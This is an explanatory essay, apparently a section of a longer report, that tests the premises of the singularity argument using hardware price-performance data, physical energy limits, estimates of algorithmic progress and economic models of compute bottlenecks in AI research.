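In a hypothetical calculation, intelligence starts at 2.7 invented units and at first rises by one unit a year. After a century it reaches about 500 and is rising by about six units a year, or little more than 1 per cent, so it keeps improving without an explosion. Princeton CITP published the calculation with Felten's conclusion that believers in the singularity have the burden of proof.

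However, this result depends on the scale. Every extra 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of skill, which is reasonable for chess, but an intelligence explosion depends on how much faster a better machine does research. Chess ratings can't show whether that speed would grow roughly linearly, like the points, or exponentially, like the odds.

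Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on what happens outside the laboratory. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy. They think this will take decades, because new methods have to become products and people then have to change how they work.

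Electric motors illustrate the delay. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, must gather experience on real roads and can expand only as their cars prove safe.

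The essay mainly denies premise 4, on the grounds that progress in computing spreads too slowly to transform everything at once. AI may spread faster than electricity did, because people can already use it on their phones and computers, and an AI system that can fill an existing job requires less reorganisation than a new kind of motor. AI companies can also use new systems in their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt them. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against a sudden transformation of daily life, but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion that begins inside those companies.

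## Will computing power keep growing?

Premise 1 of the singularity argument combines a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that the price-performance of computing keeps doubling at a roughly constant pace. The stronger one, which Kurzweil made in 2005, is that each doubling takes less time than the last. The evidence since then supports the weaker claim fairly well, even though chip makers lost one of their main sources of progress during that period, but it supports the stronger claim poorly.

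### What ended in the mid-2000s

For about three decades, a smaller transistor was also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard of IBM explained this pattern, now called Dennard scaling, in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 of their old size and reduce its voltage in the same proportion, it takes up half the area and can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power consumption is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of the voltage and the switching rate, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of its old value. Twice as many transistors therefore fit into the same space and run 1.4 times as fast, while the chip gets no hotter.

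It depended on lowering the voltage. A transistor is a switch, and a little current leaks through it even when it is off. Reducing its switch-on voltage by about a tenth of a volt can increase the leak tenfold. By the mid-2000s leakage was wasting so much power that designers could hardly lower the voltage any further. The table shows what one more round of shrinking does to a chip with and without a lower voltage.

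| | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays, speed rises | Voltage and speed stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Speed of each transistor | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Designers mostly chose the option in the last column and worked hard to remove the extra heat. In 2004, Intel sold a processor that ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second, and the fastest desktop chips now briefly reach about 6 billion. Kurzweil's 2001 calculation, in which twice as many transistors each ran twice as fast, no longer held within a few years.

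Transistor counts have kept rising, but since about 2010 they have grown more slowly than Moore's two-year doubling. The machines that print the finest patterns on silicon have also become far more expensive, as have the factories around them. If a new process fits 1.6 times as many transistors onto a wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut, but the wafer costs 1.5 times as much, each transistor is only 6 per cent cheaper. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, said it was alive. Huang was talking about cost, so their claims were partly about different things.

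### Where the gains have come from since

Price-performance kept improving because designers, who could not make one processor much faster, used the extra transistors to put many on a chip. A graphics processor has thousands of simple arithmetic units working at once. This design suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers, but it does much less for work that must be done in sequence. If 5 per cent of a program's work must happen step by step, no number of processors can make it run more than 20 times as fast.

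A second gain came from using less precise numbers. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Neural networks tolerate the rounding surprisingly well, and halving the number of bits usually at least doubles a chip's speed. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI chips at 16 bits rose by 36 per cent a year, and that shorter number formats and circuits dedicated to neural-network arithmetic added further gains. But the gains from shorter formats are nearly exhausted, because after the three halvings from 32 bits to 4, only two more are possible before reaching a single bit.

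Packaging has helped too. Manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon so closely that they behave like one chip, with stacks of memory alongside. This raises performance per chip more than performance per dollar, because the customer pays for all the silicon.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used for AI, compared Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 with its P100 of 2016. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Performance per dollar therefore doubled about every 1.7 years, after Dennard scaling had already ended.

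Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuitry to take over from integrated circuits, his fifth paradigm, by about 2019, but it has not. Memory makers stack their circuits, but processors still do most of their work in a single thin layer of silicon transistors, partly because stacked layers are hard to cool.

### Was the growth ever regular?

Ilkka Tuomi argued more radically, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), that Moore's law could not end because it "never was valid". The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33, then every 54 in the Pentium years. The number rose sharply again around 2000, largely because Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. One version of the Celeron had 7.5 million transistors, and another, released a couple of months later, had 19 million because of the added memory.

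Tuomi is right that the popular 18-month version was wrong. If the 2,250 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.5 billion, but it had about 42 million. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million. The actual count was about a fifth lower, which is a small error after 29 years and a nearly 19,000-fold increase. Tuomi's figures show that growth was uneven over periods of five or ten years, which matters to anyone forecasting the next five, but they don't rule out a long exponential trend.

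Tuomi's evidence on prices is more awkward for Kurzweil. Economists who adjusted for quality found that computers became 20 to 30 per cent cheaper each year up to the late 1980s. At that rate, prices halve every 23 to 37 months. (Tuomi gives 32 to 45 months, but that is how long prices would take to double if they *rose* by 20 to 30 per cent a year.) The estimates also depend heavily on method. For the late 1990s, one study he cites found that desktop computer prices fell by 41 per cent a year, while another found that personal computer prices fell by 17 per cent.

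Kurzweil published a reply to Tuomi. His case rests on price-performance, so irregular transistor counts matter little to it, and part of Tuomi's own price evidence supports him. In the series that ends with the 41 per cent fall, desktop prices fell by 18 per cent a year until 1989 and by 34 per cent a year in the early 1990s. Over the whole series, the halving time therefore shrank from three and a half years to about sixteen months, which is the kind of acceleration Kurzweil described.

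### The fitted formula against real chips

According to Kurzweil's formula from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, $1,000 should have bought 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second by the end of 2025.

The GB300 is a fair chip to test the formula on, since it accounted for more than half of the spending that Epoch AI recorded in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for one chip without its server. Nvidia rates the chip at about 15 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second with 4-bit numbers, so $1,000 buys 3.6 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about 1/300 of what the formula predicts. With 8-bit numbers, it buys about 1/900 of the prediction.

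| Hardware | Precision | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Formula for that date | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, October 2022 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 9.1 × 10¹⁵ | 20-fold |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹³ | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2,000-fold |
| Google TPU v6e, end of 2025 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 250-fold |
| GB300, end of 2025 | 4-bit | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 300-fold |
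| GB300, end of 2025 | 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 900-fold |

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for gamers, and Colossus is a supercomputer owned by the AI company xAI. Google's chip looks cheap partly because Epoch uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while a buyer of Nvidia's chips also pays Nvidia's large profit margin. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would help Kurzweil by less than a factor of two. He could object to the use of market prices, because the chart in his 2024 book plots the *best* price-performance that anyone has achieved, but even the half a trillion calculations per dollar he reported for 2024 is about 46 times less than the formula gives for that year. The blog essay *Halfway to the Singularity* also notes that his own data for 2023 fell short by about a factor of 100.

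At the end of 2025, the GB300 reached the price-performance that the formula had predicted for 2018, or for late 2016 if the numbers have 8 bits. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for one brain, in about 2034. He had expected this in 2023. The main text of his 2005 book is less optimistic than the formula. AI Impacts quotes it as predicting 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s, but at the present rate this would take until about 2039.

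Machines already have the computing power of a brain. Colossus can do 2 × 10²⁰ calculations per second, the capacity of 20,000 brains on the 2005 estimate, but it costs $7 billion.

### Steady growth held, acceleration did not

Doubling times show where the formula went wrong. In a survey of hardware trends, AI Impacts reports that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) found that growth in processor speed per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then picked up until speed per dollar was rising tenfold every 3.5 years. An earlier Epoch AI study of graphics processors found a doubling time of 2.46 years, or 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Epoch's newer figures cover AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025.

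| Hardware | Measured doubling time in years | Formula's doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, shortly before 2008 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2021 | 2.5 (2.1 for machine learning) | 1.0 |
| AI chips bought in 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The formula was almost exactly right shortly before 2008, so the acceleration Kurzweil saw was probably real. The growth rate then fell. Overall, the doubling time has fluctuated between roughly one and two and a half years, whereas double-exponential growth requires it to keep getting shorter.

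The latest estimate of the doubling time, 1.7 years, is uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Calculating from only the first and last quarters gives 2.1 years. Both figures are compatible with steady exponential growth, and both are well above 0.9 years.

Kurzweil's model fails here too. In its second loop, rising spending on computing makes price-performance grow faster. In Epoch's data, spending on AI chips rose from under $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Yet price-performance has grown more slowly than it did around 2008. Some of the effect may still be to come, because chip research takes years to produce results.

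A defender of the double exponential can argue that 15 or 20 years cover only the flattening part of one paradigm's S-curve, and that the next paradigm will return computing to the predicted curve. Catching up becomes harder every year. To match the formula at the start of 2030, price-performance would have to rise almost 8,000-fold from its level at the end of 2025, doubling about every three and a half months. At the current rate, it will rise about fivefold.

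### How much of the growth is money

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest AI models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, faster than even Kurzweil's formula predicts for price-performance. The difference comes from larger budgets and longer training.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. The speed of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. More chips and faster chips contributed about equally, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year.

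Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives the part that owes nothing to bigger budgets: about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, a doubling every two and a half years. Two machines in the data make the same point more starkly. Summit, a US government machine that led the field in 2019, cost about $200 million in today's money. Colossus had more than 50 times its speed in 2025 but cost 35 times as much. (Governments often get discounts, so this pair probably understates the progress.)

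For training runs, a rough split looks like this:

| Source of growth in training computing | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More money spent on the machine | 1.9 | 45% |
| More calculations per dollar, including lower precision | 1.6 | 32% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 23% |
| Together | 4.2 | 100% |

Each factor's share is proportional to its logarithm, because the factors multiply. The shares are approximate, since the dataset covers perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and individual cost estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. The spending figure also includes government machines, which have grown more slowly than company machines, so spending's true share may well be higher for the largest training runs.

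If the budget for the largest machine had stopped rising at Colossus's $7 billion, cheaper calculations would still make the leading machine faster, but only by a factor of 1.3 a year. After five years it would be about four times as fast as Colossus, compared with nearly 100 times on the 2019–2025 trend.

Growth in training computing would slow even more because runs can't keep getting longer either. If their length kept growing 1.4 times a year, a three-month run would become a 16-month run after five years, and its chips and methods would be out of date by the time it finished. With neither source of growth left, and price-performance rising at Epoch's 49 per cent a year, a tenfold increase in training computing would take almost six years, compared with about nineteen months recently.

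This is still exponential growth, which is all a defender of premise 1 needs. But whether the growth of 4.2 times a year continues for another decade depends mainly on budgets.

### Money, electricity and memory

The budgets are still rising. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to increase capital spending by 77 per cent from $410 billion the year before. Not all of this spending goes on AI. If the total kept growing at that rate, it would reach $4 trillion in 2029, about an eighth of current annual US economic output. Such growth has to slow within a few years unless AI brings in revenue on a similar scale.

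Electricity may become scarce sooner. According to Pilz and colleagues, the power that the leading machines need has doubled every year, from 13 megawatts for Summit to about 300 for Colossus, as much as 250,000 American households use. If that trend continued, the largest machine of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. The researchers thought manufacturers and investors could probably provide the chips and the money, and regarded power as the main constraint. Companies could ease that constraint by spreading a training run over several sites.

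So far the companies have kept up. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Doubling every year from 300 megawatts in March 2025 would have given about 850 megawatts by then. After nine more annual doublings, in 2035, a single data centre would use roughly as much electricity as the United States does now, so this trend too can continue for only a few more years.

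If the electricity supply stopped growing, progress would depend on getting more calculations out of each watt. Calculations per watt have increased by 34% a year, almost exactly as fast as the computing power that a fixed budget can buy. Growth in the leading machines' computing power would therefore slow to about the same rate whether the limit was electricity or money.

Memory is a less visible limit, because a processor can only work as fast as memory chips supply it with data. Between the P100 and the GB300, performance rose about 200-fold, but the rate of data transfer between the processor and its memory rose only about 11-fold, from 0.7 to 8 trillion bytes a second. Designers partly compensate by keeping data on the chip and reusing it. Where they can't, the arithmetic units sit idle, and the peak speeds in the tables above overstate what a buyer gets. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung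 and Micron) make nearly all of the stacked memory that AI chips need, and new factories take years to build, so supply can't quickly meet a sudden rise in demand.

### How much room physics leaves

Energy sets the more distant limits, and it also affects the cost of computing. A GB300 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity cost about $5,000, compared with $42,000 for the chip. If the chip became ten times cheaper without becoming more efficient, the electricity would cost more than the chip, and further price cuts would save the owner little.

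Colossus uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules for each 16-bit calculation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that energy efficiency could improve about 200-fold with the present kind of transistor before leakage, switching and the wires between transistors prevented any further gain. If efficiency improved 1.34-fold each year, it would reach that limit by about 2041.

A different device could go further, but Landauer's limit would still apply to it. Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about 500 million times less than Colossus uses per calculation. This ratio overstates the possible improvement, because the circuits for one 16-bit multiplication erase many bits, taken as a thousand in the table. A device working right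 at the limit would also make constant errors from thermal noise, so one row is based on 30 times the minimum energy for reliability.

| Limit on energy efficiency | Possible improvement | Factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Present kind of transistor | 200-fold | 2.3 |
| Landauer's limit, 1,000 bits erased, with a margin for reliability | 17,000-fold | 4.2 |
| Landauer's limit, 1,000 bits erased | 500,000-fold | 5.7 |
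| Landauer's limit, one bit erased | 500 million-fold | 8.7 |

By comparison, Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, which is more than eleven factors of ten beyond the GB300. Efficiency and price are different quantities, but even a $1,000 machine needs electricity. At Landauer's limit, with only one bit erased per calculation, a machine that fast would draw about 290 kilowatts, as much as some 240 households. With a thousand bits erased per calculation, it would draw 290 megawatts, nearly as much as Colossus.

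Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any, and could in principle run each calculation backwards, might use less energy. Kurzweil discusses this approach, called reversible computing, in his 2005 book. It needs extra circuitry and has to run slowly to save energy, and no commercial AI chip uses it. Without it or something equally new, computing power can probably keep growing steadily for another decade or two, but not enough to provide the hardware on which Kurzweil based his 2045 date for the singularity.

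### What would settle the question

Price-performance around 2030 should distinguish between these possibilities, provided that it is measured in the same unit. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, counting 4-bit calculations and the prices that buyers actually pay. If the doubling time stays at 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy about 2 × 10¹⁵ at the start of 2030, well short of the 3 × 10¹⁸ that Kurzweil's formula requires. A result below about 7 × 10¹⁴ would mean that the doubling time had grown to more than four years and that Modis's S-curve was levelling off.

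Growth comes in spurts, so the comparison should cover at least two generations of chips. It would be most informative if spending had levelled off by then, because a spending boom now funds chip makers' research. For the 2040s, the sign to look for is a working device that uses much less energy per calculation than the best silicon transistors could, at a price that buyers outside laboratories would pay.

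## Can better algorithms take over from better hardware?

Once budgets stop rising, the computing power of the largest machines will grow more slowly. AI could still improve at its old pace if better algorithms reached the same results with less computation. If this algorithmic progress is fast and needs no extra hardware, the singularity argument could still hold after chips stop getting cheaper. But if the progress depends on ever larger computers, premise 2, that algorithms turn computing power into ability, can't make up for a failure of premise 1.

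### Same result, less computation

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and seeing how much less training compute later methods need to reach it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, a network could match AlexNet's performance with 1/44 of the training compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

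Language models are harder to compare, because old and new ones have rarely taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F the training compute, k the benefit of extra computing and b the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, so that only F varied. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who only wanted to keep C constant could therefore let k ln F fall by 0.297 each year, which means dividing the training compute by

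e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The leading models' scores rose by 0.55 a year in total, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On these figures, AI would keep improving at a little over half that rate if training compute stopped growing. This estimate is very uncertain, because the part of the gain that did not come from extra compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 a year.

### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

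The best-known older estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that measured performance by how well a model predicts text. The training compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7-fold a year that people usually round to three. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or between 6.4-fold and 1.8-fold a year. The estimate may be too high because developers were also buying more computing while they adopted better algorithms. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that allowing for this could cut the total gain about tenfold.

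Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 around their central figure of six, mostly because k is uncertain. If extra computing adds little to ability, better algorithms must account for more of the improvement. The first two Llama families imply yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, and the third implies twentyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the third but had no strong reason to leave it out.

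The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each level of ability, it tracks the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. On average, the compute needed to reach a given level fell about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. That average depends on weights the author chose by judgment.

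| Estimate | What counts as the same result | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Accuracy of text prediction | 2.7-fold | 140-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on 38 tests | 6-fold | 7,800-fold |
| MIRI | Score on a commercial index of AI ability | 60-fold | 780-million-fold |

Much of the gap between the last two rows arises because catching up is easier than leading. The first developer to reach a level of ability doesn't know how to get there with the least computing. Later developers know the level is reachable, and they can train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. The small model then looks very efficient because nobody counts the computing that went into the large one. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models for this reason. A catch-up rate helps predict how soon an ability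 will spread to models that need less computing, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve on a fixed amount of computing.

A few unusual models, such as xAI's Grok models, which used a lot of computing for their ability, can also distort a catch-up rate. In the comments on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author lists three levels of ability where these models didn't affect the rate. Gains at those levels were still 16-fold to 26-fold a year, so outliers explain only part of the high figure.

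The estimates also cover different periods. The 2024 study ends before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. By one estimate, that change alone improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, says the computing needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. That figure includes better training data as well as better algorithms. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forum survey, mentions another estimate of about tenfold for improvements made after a model's main training, but warns that this estimate has serious limitations.

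A three- to tenfold gain a year seems reasonable for leading models. Even threefold is well above the growth in price-performance, which is about 1.5-fold a year.

### Gains that appear only at scale

All three rates in the table rest on the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models. They started with a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid its later refinements one at a time. Most refinements saved less than half the computing. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the Transformer design itself, gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the older type of network that reads text one word at a time, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

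That was at a modest level of accuracy. At a higher level, the LSTM needed 29 times as much training compute as the Transformer, and the researchers estimate a ratio of about 77 at the scale of the leading models of 2017. But the later refinements saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale the researchers tested.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the largest models of 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from contributes another 3.7. Both improvements matter more at large scale, and together they make up 88 per cent of the gain, measured in doublings. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. For a developer who trained only small models, with about 10¹⁶ calculations each, the total gain would have been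 about 20-fold, compared with the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years.

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which algorithm is the baseline. If nobody invented anything and developers trained the same kind of Transformer with 4.1 times as much computation each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by 63 per cent a year. A Transformer that uses only part of the network for each word would show no progress relative to an ordinary Transformer, because it would stay twice as efficient as computation grew.

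The 63 per cent figure allows a rough estimate of what a hardware slowdown would do. It implies that ten times more computing slightly more than doubles the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM. If budgets stopped rising and training compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, in line with price-performance, the advantage would grow by about 15 per cent a year. If training compute stopped growing, so would the advantage. Some of the gains researchers have credited to better algorithms are therefore a delayed benefit of bigger computers.

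Algorithmic progress would not necessarily stop if hardware stopped improving. Developers who switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2017 immediately got most of the benefit available at their scale, and an equally good successor to the Transformer would do the same on today's machines. But such inventions are rare, so progress would probably come in occasional jumps.

The evidence for scale dependence is good, but the exact figures are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million learned numbers, one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the calculation extrapolates to about a million times more computing than the small runs used. Tadepalli cites a total of 6,930 from another version of the same study, about twice the 3,360 above. LSTMs might also look better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for this kind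 of scale dependence and found hardly any, but it fitted curves to published models that differed in many ways at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained matched models, which is a more direct test. Their study did not cover reasoning models or any other invention after 2023.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two simple equations for capability, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If algorithms help equally at every scale, capability is A × T, and better algorithms can replace hardware indefinitely. At the opposite extreme, capability is min(A, T) × T. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Capability increases only if T also rises, so raising T to 20 brings it to 400.

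They then argue that the past may be a poor guide, because companies expected to have much more computing every year and so looked for algorithms that would work well on larger machines. If hardware stopped improving, companies would have a strong incentive to look for other kinds. This is plausible, but nobody yet knows whether such algorithms exist or how much computing they would save.

### Can more researchers replace missing chips?

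Hardware could also limit the search for new algorithms. AI systems may soon do the work of a vast number of researchers, but they would still have to test their ideas, which can take a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products. Most of the rest went into experiments. If those experiments can't be made smaller, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips will spend most of their time waiting to run them.

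Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the computing available for research, L is the labour of researchers, human or artificial, and γ is the weight of computing. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, that fixed supply caps research effort, however many researchers there are. The table shows what happens when K stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

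| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold | No ceiling |
| 1 | 32-fold | No ceiling |
| 0.89 | 15-fold | 270-fold |
| 0 | No increase | No increase |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that keeps its costs down should respond according to

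ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w their pay and r the price of computing. In the data, a 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with 2.58 per cent more computing per employee. Taken at face value, σ is 2.58, and computing and labour replace each other easily.

But leading models were growing too, so an experiment of nearly full size took more computing every year. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of research computing with the number of such experiments that computing could support. These experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, but companies had kept paying for them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one can't be distinguished from zero, the last row of the table. The same purchases support opposite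 conclusions, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of computing or a certain number of large experiments.

The data don't show which of the two results is right. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing went into research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That keeps the number of large experiments constant by assumption, in the version where this number matters most. They took the fraction from a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The later estimate for the same company and year, with nine tenths outside the final training runs, suggests a ratio about 27 times higher, although the categories may not match exactly. A constant error would have little effect, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both results.

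Even the first result is uncertain, because σ came out at 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling, although 0.89 is close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. The third row of the table shows that such a ceiling would still allow a very large speed-up, so a bottleneck in the strict economic sense need not matter much in practice.

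People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers need less computing. They can choose more promising ideas, design more informative tests, or run small experiments and extrapolate. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. Human researchers already use these methods, so they would remove the computing bottleneck only if AI kept getting better at them. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that small tests could mislead, because the most valuable ideas may look unimpressive at that scale.

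Some research does not need large experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. Engineers can check gains like this quickly. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that such improvements may soon run out. For example, if code already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, even perfect code would run only twice as fast.

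The companies' behaviour suggests that they find AI labour worth the chips it uses. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI systems writing code had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less. This growth shows that the first large increase in AI labour was valuable, but not that a further tenfold or hundredfold increase would be. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings on substitution inconclusive.

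### What a fixed ability costs

Prices offer a partly independent check on these rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running a model that reaches a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. For leading models, this cost fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, the paper looks only at open models, which anyone may download and run. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it attributes a gain of about threefold a year to better algorithms. For one set of graduate-level science questions, Tadepalli puts the figure at 3.2, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

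This closely matches the older estimate for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar halving times: eight months for training models to predict text, six months as a guess by Dario Amodei, and seven and a half months for the price of running models. Their agreement makes a rate of around threefold more believable, although they aren't three measurements of the same thing.

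Unadjusted prices have fallen much faster, by between ninefold and 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. One reason is that developers can use more computing in training so that the model needs less when it runs, for instance by training a small model for much longer than usual. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute makes a model about ten times cheaper to run. The price then falls even though total computing may have risen.

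Prices per token can mislead in the other direction. A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token. What a customer cares about is the price of a completed task:

price per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

A tenfold fall in token prices is weak evidence that AI labour has become ten times cheaper. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds one time in five. Each attempt costs 2 cents and each completed task costs 10 cents. A newer reasoning model costs $1 per million tokens, but uses 40,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds four times in five. Each attempt now costs 4 cents and each completed task costs 5 cents. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the price per completed task has only halved. This assumes that detecting a failure costs nothing. If a person has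 to check every answer, the more reliable model saves much more.

### What would settle it

Testing whether better algorithms can replace better hardware would require training an old design and a new one at several scales, up to nearly the largest models, and comparing how much computing each needs for the same result. If the new design saved the same proportion at every scale, AI could keep improving quickly on a fixed supply of chips. If the saving grew with scale, a hardware slowdown would slow algorithmic progress too. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish these efficiency measurements, along with the training compute of their models since 2024, which outsiders can now only guess. In Tadepalli's model of an intelligence explosion, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

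The dispute over experiments needs a different test, ideally one that gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compares their progress. That is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of people. They also suggest the still cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

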